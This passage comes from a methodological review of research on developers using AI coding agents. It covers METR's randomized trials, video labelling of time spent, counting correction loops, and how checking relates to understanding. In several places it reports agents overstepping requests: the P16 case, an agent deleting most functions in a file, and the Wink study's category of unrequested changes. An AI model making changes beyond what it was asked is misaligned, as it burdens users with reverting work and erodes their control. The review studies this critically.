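Becker and colleagues warned from the start against applying the result to other settings. The developers knew their code extremely well and had high standards for it, so an agent could help them less than it would have helped a newcomer. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research inside an AI company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, whereas METR could publish far more about the 2025 trial, which used mostly public code.

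### What the labellers did

METR asked the developers to record their screens with Loom, a video service, whenever they worked on a task. It then hired people by the hour to label the videos. The labellers had to be good programmers who had used Cursor's agent, since someone new to the tool would struggle to tell a prompt from a search.

A labeller claimed a video from a shared list, watched it, and noted when each activity began and ended, saving the notes in 20-minute portions if the video was longer than that. The labeller then went back and labelled each stretch. Stretches could be any length. The resolution of about ten seconds applied to their boundaries, where the instructions allowed errors of a few seconds but not of ten or more. The note-taking tool had a default playback rate of 5, apparently five times normal speed, at which a four-second look at a changed line lasts less than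 a second. Labellers could slow the playback down.

There were 27 fine categories under eight headings:

- writing code
- testing and debugging
- reading or searching for information
- using Git, which keeps track of versions of the code, or managing the programming environment
- prompting AI
- waiting for AI
- reviewing AI output
- idle time and anything else

The fine categories separate, for example, reading code from reading documentation, and running tests from checking a result by hand. Labellers could write "unknown" when they could not tell what was happening, or suggest a new label. Six labels applied only to AI:

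| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Writing a prompt | The developer is writing an instruction to the AI |
| Waiting on generation | The developer is waiting for code or a reply |
| Reading generation | The developer is reviewing what the AI proposed |
| Generation taken | The developer accepts the output and does not later discard it |
| Generation rejected | The developer declines the output, or accepts it and later reverts it |
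| Cleaning AI code | The developer tidies accepted code but keeps most of it |

Whether a change is labelled "taken" or "rejected" depends on what happens afterwards. If a developer accepts a change and undoes it ten minutes later, the labeller has to go back and mark it as rejected. This is stricter than the Copilot telemetry, which logged an acceptance as soon as the programmer pressed Tab, and it makes some correction loops directly visible. But the two labels describe events and appear in the same list as labels for states, and the instructions contain no rule for how many seconds a rejection should occupy.

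For each use of AI, labellers also noted the model, the interface and the purpose, such as fixing a bug, writing tests or searching the code.

A stretch that mixed reading and writing counted entirely as writing if the developer was writing for more than half of it. Reading got its own label only if it lasted more than about 30 seconds, so many short looks at the surrounding code are counted as writing.

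The labels also split checking across categories. Reading the AI's changes counts as reviewing, but running the test suite on them counts as testing, as it would for code the developer had typed. Cleaning is mostly repair. The combined share for reviewing and cleaning therefore does not measure verification effort as defined earlier, because it leaves out the tests and includes the repairs.

### From 128 recordings to 74

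The labellers coded 128 recordings, totalling 143 hours, or 29% of the time developers spent on the tasks. Before calculating the time budget, Becker and colleagues removed recordings that showed forbidden use of AI, had broken video for more than 10% of their length, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. That left 74 recordings, totalling 84 hours, or about 17% of all the time spent on the tasks. The paper does not give the number removed for each reason.

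The third rule makes the data cleaner but may also have changed the mix of work in it. A developer could easily fail the 20% test by leaving the recorder on while doing something else and reporting only active time, or by making long changes after a review without recording them. Interrupted work is therefore probably under-represented, although it is where one would look for the effects of waiting on an agent.

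The figures from the trial have different denominators:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 19% longer with AI | 246 tasks, with self-reported times |
| Forbidden use of AI in 3 cases | 54 labelled recordings of tasks without AI |
| Time budget | 74 recordings that passed the filters |
| 4% waiting, 9% reviewing or cleaning | The 44 of those 74 that allowed AI |
| Under 44% of AI output accepted | Cursor's logs for 13 developers |

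With 44 recordings on one side, the comparison group without AI consists of only 30.

### Where the time went

When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time both on writing code and on reading or searching for information. Some of the difference went to prompting, waiting (about 4% of their time), and reviewing and cleaning AI output (about 9%). The share of idle time, when nothing was happening on the screen, was also somewhat higher.

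The average recording in the filtered set lasted 68 minutes, so 4% is nearly three minutes and 9% is about six. In the exit survey, 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI code they used, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. Whether six minutes was enough for that depends on how much code the AI wrote in each task, which the time budget does not include.

Tasks took longer with AI, so bars of equal height on the published chart represent more minutes with AI than without, as Newman (2025) points out in *Not So Fast*, an article written with early access to the study. After adjusting for this, he found that developers spent roughly the same time in both conditions on testing and debugging, and on Git and the environment. They spent considerably more time idle with AI, and saved less time on writing and research than the chart suggests.

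*Cursor makes developers less effective?*, an article in the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reported instead that people using AI spent less time testing. The chart appears to show this if one reads a smaller share of the time as fewer minutes. The invented figures below, for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 125 with it, show how the mistake arises.

| Activity | Without AI | With AI | Change in minutes |
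|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 min (40%) | 35 min (28%) | −5 |
| Reading and searching | 20 min (20%) | 15 min (12%) | −5 |
| Testing | 25 min (25%) | 25 min (20%) | 0 |
| Prompting | 0 | 10 min (8%) | +10 |
| Waiting | 0 | 5 min (4%) | +5 |
| Reviewing AI output | 0 | 15 min (12%) | +15 |
| Idle and other | 15 min (15%) | 20 min (16%) | +5 |

The share of time spent testing falls by five percentage points, although the developer tests for as long as before. The idle share rises only from 15% to 16%, but idle time grows by a third. To explain why a task took longer, one has to compare minutes. Becker and colleagues publish a chart of average minutes, but the chart in their main text shows percentages.

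Most of the slowdown must have come from something other than waiting for the AI. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and, as in the trial, 119 with it. Waiting takes up 4% of the time with AI, or a little under five minutes. If the AI had answered instantly and nothing else had changed, the task would still have taken about 114 minutes, 14% longer than without AI.

Developers may still have lost more time to waiting than was labelled as waiting. Newman suggests that people lose concentration while an AI tool runs, which might explain some of the idle time. The label for waiting covers only the period when the AI is generating. If it finishes in 30 seconds and the developer comes back after five minutes, the remaining four and a half minutes count as idle or unrelated activity. The labels don't show whether the agent caused that extra time.

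### Checking the rules and the clocks

METR also used the recordings to check whether developers followed the rules. In the 54 labelled recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed, labellers found three in which the developer used it anyway, at least once apparently by accident. That is about 6%, but with so few recordings the true rate could be from roughly 1% to 15%. METR had dropped one developer for widespread cheating in a first batch of tasks and excluded that developer's work from all the results.

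Three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 are too few to explain the result. If AI had been saving time, some forbidden use would have made the saving look smaller but could not have turned it into a 19% slowdown. The recordings would have missed any use of a chatbot on a phone or second computer.

Developers mostly used AI when they were allowed to. Becker and colleagues report that developers didn't use it in only 16.4% of the 44 recordings where it was permitted. The denominator must be slightly off, since 16.4% of 44 is 7.2 recordings, but the share is clearly low.

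The other check was of the developers' self-reported times, on which the main result depends. If developers had overstated their time more on tasks with AI than on tasks without it, the slowdown could have been an artefact. Becker and colleagues recalculated the slowdown from the total length of the recordings and got 25%, compared with 24% from self-reports on the same tasks.

This is good evidence that reporting errors did not create the slowdown. It doesn't show that individual reports were accurate, because developers who left ten minutes out of every task would have produced a similar comparison. The paper also doesn't state how many tasks this check covered or whether it included those that failed the 20% rule. If the check excluded those tasks, the two sets of times were bound to agree fairly well.

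The developers timed their work reasonably well but misjudged how AI affected the time it took. They needed only a clock to report a task's length, but estimating any time saved meant imagining the same task done without AI. A recording cannot help with that because it shows only what they did.

### Short videos and a single labeller

Labelling takes a long time, so METR began early in the trial and assigned shorter recordings first to finish as many as possible. As a result, the average recording in the time budget lasted 68 minutes, while the average task in the trial took two hours. According to Newman, many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the chart, partly because short videos take less time to label.

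One developer reported spending at least an hour on a problem with AI before reverting everything and solving it by hand. Episodes like that make recordings longer, and longer recordings were less likely to be labelled. The time budget therefore probably understates the time spent on failed attempts, and AI may have slowed developers less on the labelled tasks than in the trial as a whole.

Developers also often left the recorder off when making small changes after a review. These changes averaged only about 15 minutes per task with AI and 9 without, and the difference was not statistically significant. But this is when a developer would fix faults that a colleague had found in the AI's code, so the recordings miss some late corrections.

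The paper reports no measure of inter-coder agreement. METR checked one submission in ten against its own labels and paid a $250 bonus if the timing was close enough. This gave labellers a reason to be careful, but Becker and colleagues do not report how many passed or which categories the labellers confused. Each video apparently had one labeller, so differences in labelling could be mistaken for differences between developers, as with the self-labelled Copilot sessions.

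Timing errors could matter for the 4% of time labelled as waiting. Three minutes of waiting in a 68-minute recording might consist of eight or nine 20-second waits. If a labeller is off by three seconds at each end, which the instructions permit, the length of a single wait can be wrong by 30%. Random errors would largely cancel over 44 recordings, but errors from a habit the labellers share, such as starting the wait only when the developer stops scrolling, would not.

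Labellers could also see whether a developer was using AI. A motionless screen looks like reviewing if it shows an AI suggestion and like "thinking", a separate label, if it shows ordinary code. The shift from thinking to reviewing may therefore come partly from how labellers interpreted pauses. The findings that developers typed less and prompted more are much more reliable, because both activities are easy to see.

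### Distraction, and the knowledge of being watched

The developers gave different accounts of waiting for the AI. One told METR that larger changes took it a couple of minutes. Another reported "never waiting for more than like 20 seconds". A third said he spent the time on Twitter.

Quentin Anthony, a participant whom The Pragmatic Engineer quotes at length, thinks people spend "30 mins scrolling" while waiting for a 30-second generation, which is clearly an exaggeration. He recommended using the wait for a related subtask if the work needs concentration and for email if it does not. He also limited his time working with the model, because he found it hard to give up when it seemed close to a solution. Another participant described drifting to social media and staying there long after the AI had finished, and planned to use a setting that rings a bell when a run ends.

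That participant added that it had happened much less during the trial, when he was being more conscientious. A third wrote that the recordings had kept him from switching to other things, because he felt someone was always watching. Becker and colleagues report that developers generally did not feel that the recording and note-taking affected their work much. These two accounts suggest that it did affect at least some of them, in the direction expected from reactivity.

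Being observed probably lowered idle time in both conditions, but more with AI, since the pauses while it generates are an obvious time to look at something else. Unobserved, the same developers might have been idle for a larger share of their time with AI than the published figure.

Taking part in the trial also changed how developers used AI. By Newman's count, only 70 of the 246 tasks came from developers who said they had used it as they normally would. The rest came from developers who said they had been experimenting with it or using it as much as possible.

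The recordings intruded somewhat on privacy, though less than they would in a company, because the projects were open source. The codebook has labels for unrelated activity, such as watching a video, and for messages to teammates on services like Slack. Those teammates were not participants, and METR's published instructions do not mention them. METR told developers that it might watch the videos for quality control or analyse them with private language models, but would not share them with people outside METR. It gave the paid labellers access to its Loom account. The instructions to participants do not mention labellers, so developers may not have expected hired strangers to review an hour of their work a few seconds at a time.

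### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, by which time agents that work for longer without help, such as Claude Code, had spread among programmers. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. As before, METR assigned each task at random after the developer had submitted it. METR (2026) reported these estimates in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
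|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates have the opposite sign from the earlier one, but both of their intervals include zero. The new developers also came from a wider range of projects, some of them small and recent, so experience with the trial does not by itself explain the difference between −18% and −4%. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers the experiment very weak evidence of how much.

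Its main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some would not take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

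Random assignment doesn't correct for developers' choice of which tasks to submit. If they hold back the ones on which they expect AI to help most, the trial measures AI's effect only on the rest. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made developers less willing to accept working without AI on some tasks. A participant in the first trial later wrote that he, too, had held back tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to risk having to do without AI.

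*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, fits this explanation. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks developers held back resembled this second group, or would have been sped up even more, leaving them out would have lowered the average speedup. The submitted tasks alone are not enough to estimate by how much.

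The other difficulty was timing the work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once. When tasks overlap like this, it is unclear what "the time a task took" means.

Suppose a developer has two tasks, each of which would take 50 minutes by hand. With an agent, each needs ten minutes of prompting, a 40-minute run and ten minutes of review. She writes the first prompt, starts that agent, writes the second prompt and starts another. She reviews each result when it is ready, and finishes both tasks after 70 minutes. There are three reasonable ways to count her time:

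| What counts as the time for a task | Minutes per task | Compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| From the first prompt to the end of the review | 60 | 20% longer |
| Half of the 70-minute session | 35 | 30% shorter |
| Her own prompting and reviewing | 20 | 60% shorter |

All three describe the same morning, and an experiment could report a slowdown or a large speedup depending on which one its participants meant. Some developers in the follow-up told METR they found it hard to report their time because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran.

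While a developer reviews one agent's result, a second agent may still be running, perhaps in a hidden window. A recording labelled as in the first trial, with one label per stretch, would capture only the review. Assigning whole tasks to one condition or the other does not solve this either. Whoever labels the recording needs a separate track for each agent, showing when it started and stopped, alongside the developer's track. Agents' own logs can supply those times, and METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) was an early attempt to use such records instead of timing tasks.

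## Handing over and correcting work with an editing agent

METR's labellers marked when a developer rejected an AI change, but the time budget does not show what the developer had asked for or tried next. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) examines both. The researchers, all at Microsoft, watched developers use Cursor's agent on open issues, which are unresolved bug reports and feature requests. An earlier draft, *Sharp Tools* (2025), includes their two codebooks.

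### Nineteen developers and 33 issues

The researchers invited 43 colleagues who had recently contributed to large, active open-source projects that Microsoft manages. Seventeen accepted, and two more joined on a colleague's recommendation. Eighteen had used GitHub Copilot's chat in their regular work, but only three had used Cursor. For the study, each participant used Cursor 0.47 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for about an hour in early 2025.

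All but one of the developers worked by remote control on a researcher's computer during a video call, thinking aloud while the researchers recorded video, sound and the screen. This protected their privacy fairly well, since their own files and messages stayed off the recorded machine and the code was open source. It also removed their usual distractions and meant an observer was on the call. The observer told them to try the AI for everything and had a list of reminders for anyone who fell silent. One was a question about how their current activity was relevant to the task, which is the kind of question that can change what people do. The study therefore probably overstates both how much developers use an agent and how closely they attend to it.

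The researchers coded the developers' actions using a list adapted from CUPS, the list in the Copilot study. They added codes for following the agent live, stopping it, and returning to an earlier point in the conversation. They kept the code "deferring thought", which developers may mention when they think aloud. They used another codebook for the conversation with the agent.

Cohen's kappa was 0.92 for the actions and 0.89 for the conversation, but these scores are limited evidence of reliability. They come from a single session, which one author coded and another recoded using the same time segments, so the two never had to agree on where an activity began. The researchers did not analyse how long activities lasted, because thinking aloud affects timing. They recorded only whether each activity occurred after a given prompt or during a given issue, so the study has no measure of how participants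 divided their time.

The developers sent 269 prompts on 33 issues. They dropped four issues for outside reasons, such as doubting that the reported problem was real. They solved 16 of the other 29 (55%), meaning they were satisfied enough with the code to submit it to the project. Six of the 16 solutions still needed configuration or tests that did not fit into the session.

### What the prompts handed over

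Kumar and colleagues describe the handover in three ways:

| | Categories | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the job | The whole issue at once, or one sub-task at a time | 10 of 17 participants with GitHub issues handed over the whole issue |
| Knowledge supplied | Context, such as the issue text or an error log, or the developer's expert knowledge | Expert knowledge in 49% of prompts for new changes and 65% of prompts for refinements |
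| Response sought | New code, a refinement of earlier code, an explanation or a test | 52% of prompts for code changes sought refinements |

A coder needs to see a series of prompts to judge the size of the job, because a single prompt such as "add a test for this function" could be the whole job or the third of five steps. Developers who handed over sub-tasks used 11.0 prompts per issue on average, compared with 7.0 for those who handed over whole issues, so prompt counts partly reflect how people divide up a job.

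The codes for knowledge separate what the agent could have found out from what only the developer knew. One developer told the agent that its solution had build errors, which it could have discovered by running the build. Another supplied expert knowledge, explaining that the project usually sets no upper limit on a version number. In doing so, the developer made a decision the agent would otherwise have made.

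Developers supplied expert knowledge more often after seeing the agent's work than at the start. A correction may therefore contain something the developer already knew but had not thought to mention, or had not wanted to type out. Counting such a correction simply as the agent's mistake would be misleading.

### Which strategies went with success

The success rates below leave out the four issues that developers dropped for outside reasons.

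| What the developer did on the issue | Success if they did | Success if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in sub-tasks instead of handing over the whole issue | 83% | 38% |
| Supplied expert knowledge | 14 of 22 (64%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Asked for refinements | 13 of 19 (68%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Wrote or edited code by hand | 11 of 14 (79%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Tested or debugged by hand | 10 of 19 (53%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

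There are so few issues that classifying one differently can noticeably change these percentages. The figures for writing code by hand come from the draft. The published version has 73% and 36%, which would result from moving one unsuccessful issue from the right-hand group to the left-hand group.

The developers also chose their own strategies, so the table does not show that the strategies caused the success. One developer preferred to hand over self-contained issues whole and to guide the agent when an issue touched several parts of the code. If others did the same, the issues handed over whole were easier, which makes the gap between 83% and 38% more striking. But the type of issue mattered too. Developers solved all five bugs that affected only the user interface but only five of the other 13, and the paper does not compare strategies within each type.

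The result for refinements is the hardest to interpret, because developers may keep refining when they are close to a solution and stop when they are getting nowhere. Successful issues took 10.3 prompts on average and unsuccessful ones took 7.1, so a session with many corrections may have gone better than one with few.

### Whether watching counts as effort

Cursor lets people do other work while the agent runs, but the developers followed the run live for 84% of their prompts. The researchers coded later review separately, and the paper reports that developers reviewed the changed lines or the agent's explanation after 75% of responses. That figure seems to apply only to responses that changed code, since developers reviewed the changed lines after 67% of those and only the explanation after another 8%.

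Chen and colleagues compared Copilot with an agent in April and May 2025, and their results depend heavily on how time spent watching is counted. Their 20 participants were students who used Copilot every week but had never used an agent. Each worked for 40 minutes with Copilot, using a chat model of their choice, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in random order. Each participant's two tasks were of the same type, which was either analysing data from the web, adding a feature to a software library, or fixing a bug.

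With the agent, 60% of the students produced a correct solution, compared with 25% with Copilot. That is 12 students against five. Among correct solutions, the average user effort was 12.5 minutes with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot, but the researchers measured effort differently in the two conditions. With Copilot they counted all the time from start to finish. With the agent they added up only the gaps between its runs:

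effort = Σ (start of the next run − end of the previous run)

A gap includes time spent reading the result, thinking, typing the next prompt and taking breaks. It leaves out everything the student did while the agent was running. Including the running time raises the agent's average to 27.9 minutes, slightly more than Copilot's.

The agent therefore halved the effort only if the students were free during the 15.4 minutes it ran. If they had watched for 84% of that time, in line with the share of prompts in the Cursor study, their effort would have been 12.5 + 0.84 × 15.4, or about 25.4 minutes, practically the same as with Copilot. One student complained of just sitting there. The averages also come from partly different students and tasks, because nobody finished either data task with Copilot.

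55% of the students agreed that they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's (p = 0.07 for the ratings as a whole). One student had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. People can only correct what they notice, so few corrections may mean either that the work was good or that nobody understood it well enough to object.

### One correction, step by step

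Kumar and colleagues briefly describe a correction by participant P16. The table breaks the correction into steps and adds the codes each step would get under their codebooks.

| Step | What happened | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Request | P16 asked for a particular change | Prompt submitted, seeking a new change |
| Agent run | The agent made changes beyond the request | New code change |
| Inspection | P16 noticed the extra changes | Verifying code |
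| Objection | P16 rejected the change | Rejected code change |
| New request | P16 told the agent to make only the requested change | Prompt submitted, seeking a refinement |
| End | Not reported | Accepted code change, or none |

P16's inspection is inferred from the objection, which P16 could not have made without it. The label for the new request is also debatable. P16 had rejected the change, which left no code to refine, so another annotator might reasonably have chosen "new change".

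This correction is easy to find because P16 clicked a button to reject the code. Developers clicked it after only 10% of the agent's code changes, although 52% of their prompts for code changes asked for refinements. They usually kept the imperfect code and told the agent what to fix. Counting rejections in telemetry would therefore miss most of the corrections.

A transcript could miss some corrections. In ten issues, the only code developers wrote by hand was edits to the agent's code, and such edits may not be mentioned in the conversation.

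### When a second prompt is a correction

After the agent finishes, a new prompt may correct the result, start a planned next step or reflect a change of mind. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked for pagination and built a page that scrolls endlessly, when the developer had wanted separate pages. If the developer then wrote "use separate pages", that would be a correction, but the same words could come from a developer who had wanted endless scrolling and changed their mind after seeing it.

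*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) offers a way to distinguish corrections, next steps and changes of mind. From a recorded session, a language model lists the user's goals, the criteria for meeting each goal, and the conditions under which the user raised or dropped it. In these terms, a correction responds to an unmet criterion of a goal the user has already raised. A next step is a new goal raised once its condition is met, such as writing a test after a feature works. In a change of mind, the user drops or replaces a goal.

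To test whether these lists capture users' reasons, the researchers used them to simulate the users of 89 recorded sessions. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, redid each session with instructions to avoid the actions the real user had objected to, and again with instructions to repeat them. The score combined success with the number of messages needed. The agent told to avoid those actions scored better in 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. The lists therefore seem to capture some of what users objected to, but not reliably enough to judge individual cases.

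Agents also correct themselves. An agent may run a test, see it fail, edit the code and try again several times within one run. *Wink* (2026), a study of coding agents' misbehaviour, has separate categories for unrequested changes, which users may have to revert, and for loops in which the agent repeats itself without progress. These loops use computing time, but they take up the user's time only if the user watches or waits for the agent.

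A workable counting rule has four parts:

1. A loop opens when the person rejects, reverts or edits the agent's output, or objects to it in a prompt, and the person or the agent then tries again for the same goal.
2. It closes when the person accepts the result, moves on without objecting, or gives up the goal. Further objections before that are extra rounds of the same loop. If the record stops too early to show the end, the loop is unfinished.
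3. A request for something outside the original goal is a next step, and a replacement of the goal is a change of mind. Coders mark cases they cannot decide as unclear and report how many there are.
4. Repairs that the agent makes within one run are retries, which coders count separately. The person's time counts only if the recording shows them following or waiting.

Under this rule, P16's rejection and new request open a loop because P16 is still pursuing the goal of the original request. The loop is unfinished and has one round. If P16 had also asked for another feature in that prompt, the feature would count as a next step. If P16 had rejected the change and then dropped the matter, the rejection would not have opened a loop.

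### Corrections in thousands of sessions

Two studies from 2026 use language models as judges to count corrections on a much larger scale. Their results are not directly comparable with the Cursor study's because the tools and units differ.

| | Tools and models | Period | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Cursor 0.47 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Early 2025 | A prompt to refine earlier code | 52% of prompts for code changes |
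| Tang and colleagues | Cursor, Copilot, Claude Code and others; models mostly unrecorded | September 2024 to April 2026 | A breakdown to which the developer visibly objects | 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions |
| Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat* | Mostly Claude Code | Early 2026 to September 2026 | A prompt that corrects, rejects or reports a failure | About 46% of prompts |

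Tang and colleagues found fewer than one episode per session. *SWE-chat* has almost 18,000 sessions with about 229,000 prompts, so a rate of 46% would mean nearly six objections per session. Some of the difference arises because sessions in the larger collection were often very short. The studies also count different units. If a developer reports the same failure four times, *SWE-chat* counts four prompts, but Tang and colleagues, who had a model read each session as a whole, might count one episode.

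The filtering was also stricter. A second pass by the model, GPT-5.4, removed 46% of the episodes found in the first pass. In some of these, the model had flagged agent behaviour that the developer had not objected to. Two human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine.

These records rarely show how a loop ends. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes, and 91.49% of those resolutions required an explicit correction from the developer. The episodes without a visible resolution did not necessarily fail, since a satisfied developer may just close the window. Developers who fix the code themselves appear only if they also complain to the agent.

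Comparing the agent's code with what people save reveals some of the corrections they make without telling the agent. Baumann and colleagues found that 59% of the code agents wrote survived into commits, the versions that developers save to a project's history. In the earlier April 2026 release of the same dataset, the share was 44%. Agents may have improved, or the later, larger release may cover different people and projects. Everyone in the dataset had chosen to publish their session logs, and the researchers removed names, email addresses and passwords before releasing the data.

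*FlightRecorder* (Dick, Bliem and colleagues, 2026) presents a VS Code extension that tracks code within a session. It saves a snapshot whenever Copilot's agent pauses after editing files, and links the snapshot to the request behind the edit. It records only the chosen project and keeps the data on the developer's computer. In a trial with 18 students, it produced valid data for 16. But it saves each edit before the developer has reviewed it, so researchers can only infer that an edit was rejected when the code is missing from later snapshots.

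Code can change repeatedly without anyone correcting it. In one pair's session, the agent wrote a function, and later edits added optional parameters to it. When the researchers looked at the code, the pair appeared to have finished the required part of the assignment and then returned to the function to add two optional features. On a timeline, these edits could look like a series of repairs.

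## Checking the agent's work, asking it to check and understanding the result

A correction shows that a person found a fault in an agent's work, but accepting the work without comment doesn't show whether they checked it, asked the agent to check it, or did neither, or whether they can explain how it works. Qiao and colleagues built a method called Say, Do, Understand to tell these cases apart by comparing what developers write to an agent, what they do on the screen, and what they can explain afterwards.

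### Ten developers and an unfamiliar application

In March 2026, ten developers used GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to build a form for setting up tournaments in a web application that tracks golf competitions. All had at least three years of professional experience with the same web technologies, but none had seen this application, which had about 67,000 lines of code. They had up to two hours and 15 minutes. The form was divided into six tasks, each with its own automated tests, and the developers had to pass every test for one task before starting the next. They could run the 136 tests at any time but couldn't read them.

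After each task, and at the end of the session if a task was unfinished, participants explained how they had worked with Copilot and how their solution worked. They worked on a remote cloud desktop, which probably kept most of their personal files and messages out of the recordings.

| Stream | What it contains | Who coded it | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say | 380 prompts, with 37 codes for what they ask and what information they supply | Three language models; a code counted if two agreed | 0.90 on average, 0.81 at lowest |
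| Do | Screen recordings, with fourteen states and nine events | Two researchers, who both coded 20% and split the rest | 0.80 |
| Understand | Spoken explanations, with one grade for the process and one for the solution | Three language models, by majority vote | 0.88 for process, 0.81 for solution |

The three models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, also marked whether each prompt asked the agent to check its work and, if so, whether the developer gave a reason, such as a suspicious result (alpha 0.87).

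The agreement scores for prompts and explanations are probably too high, because where the models disagreed, the researchers rewrote the definitions and had new sessions of the same models code the same material again. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that a proper reliability test would need new data. All three models can also make the same mistake where a human coder would have caught it. The video coders tested agreement only after finishing the codebook, but a single agreement score of 0.80 doesn't show how often they confused watching the agent with reviewing its output.

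The process grade runs from 0 to 3 and the solution grade from 0 to 4. The models graded each solution explanation against the code the developer had submitted, so a plausible account of how such forms usually work was not enough. The understanding score is the sum of both grades for the first two tasks, with a maximum of 14.

### Passing the tests and explaining the code

One developer, P06, passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding, and told the interviewer, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another, P08, passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding. When the researchers split the developers at the median on each measure, four were high on both and four were low on both. Only P06 was high on tests and low on understanding, and only P08 was the reverse.

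The two exceptions are less alike than this suggests. P06's total of 112 tests is exactly the number in the first four tasks, so this developer completed four pieces of working software but could not explain the first two. P08's score of 10 was the lowest in the high group, one point above the best score in the low group. The published averages imply that everyone except P06 scored between 7 and 13. P08 therefore explained the work about as well as most of the others, but was slow and had not finished the second task. The gap between the high and low performance groups is just as narrow, with one developer on 67 tests in the high group and another on 65 in the low group.

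Even P06's zero for process may partly reflect unwillingness to talk rather than a lack of understanding. The score means that P06 described no action taken on the task, although P06 had sent Copilot dozens of prompts during the session.

### Asking for a check and making one

The table gives averages for each group. The 17.4% in the first row is not in the paper but follows from its other figures.

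| Group | People | Tests passed | Understanding (of 14) | Prompts asking the agent to check | Time watching the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High on both | 4 | 104.5 | 10.8 | 17.4% | 24.7% |
| P06 | 1 | 112 | 0 | 29.5% | 11.7% |
| P08 | 1 | 31 | 10 | 6.5% | 38.0% |
| Low on both | 4 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 20.0% | 11.3% |

P06 and the developers who were low on both measures asked the agent for checks most often and spent the least time running tests themselves. Qiao and colleagues claim this pattern only for their sample. The pattern is weak because the two groups of four differ by only 2.6 percentage points in how often they asked for checks. Most of the contrast comes from P06 and from P08, who probably asked for a check twice in 31 prompts.

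If the agent has just run the supplied tests and reported the results, a developer has little reason to run them again, so the pattern need not mean that people who ask for checks are careless. The study compares totals for whole sessions, so it cannot show whether a request for a check replaced the developer's own test.

Watching the agent is somewhat more strongly associated with understanding the result. Developers with high understanding scores spent 16 percentage points more of their time watching than those with low scores. The gap is still about eight points without P08 and P10, who watched for nearly 40% of their sessions. Watching may have helped developers follow what the agent was doing, or those who could already follow it may have found it more worth watching. A sample of ten people is too small to establish the association or to choose between these explanations, but it does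 show that a developer can pass most of the tests without being able to explain the code.

### Why the measures have to stay separate

Activities that look like checking can't simply be added up, because they provide different kinds of evidence. Someone monitoring a running agent has no finished result to judge. Someone reviewing output inspects the changes before accepting or rejecting them, and can do so without running anything. Someone testing the application learns how it behaves in the cases they try, but may not read any code. Asking the agent to check gives that work back to the agent, and the person may or may not read the answer.

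Adding these up could make two groups of developers look the same when they checked the agent's work differently. The developers who were low on both measures reviewed more of the agent's output than any other group but did little command-line testing, while those who were high on both spent the most time inspecting the running application. Counting requests in transcripts would be worse, because it would make P06 look like the most careful of the ten developers.

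Time spent viewing source code, which the coders do not count as checking, is also a poor indicator of understanding. The four developers who were high on both measures had code open for only 1.5% of their time, about two minutes in a full session, yet explained their solutions well. They may have learned what they needed from Copilot's replies and edit previews, which the codebook treats as a separate state.

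### Looking at the wrong thing

Someone coding a screen recording may take an open window as a sign that the developer is reading it when they aren't, or may miss that the developer is reading code in a corner of the screen. A developer who is paying full attention can still check something irrelevant. In the sales script example, the analyst caught the double subtraction by comparing one region's total with last month's report. If she had picked a region without refunds, the check would have taken just as long and missed the error.

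In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks and a coding agent set up to produce correct code, code with a defect that the automatic checks missed, or code that visibly failed the checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. A time budget would record checking in all these cases, but some participants made only generic checks or never produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and others had the evidence and misread it.

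The researchers therefore distinguish how vigilant people feel, how much they visibly check, and whether that checking could reveal a problem. The last is the hardest to measure in everyday recordings. In the experiment, the researchers knew where the defects were because they had planned them. Someone annotating a recording of real work usually doesn't know whether the code contains a fault, so they can't tell a good check that found nothing from a poor one.

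### What eye tracking adds

An eye tracker estimates where on the screen a person is looking. Researchers mostly analyse fixations, in which the eye rests on one point for about a fifth of a second or more, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. Eye tracking can distinguish a window someone is looking at from one that is merely open. It can also reveal comparisons that leave no other trace. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) found that developers tended to look back and forth between AI-generated code and its comments, which a video would not show if both were already on the screen.

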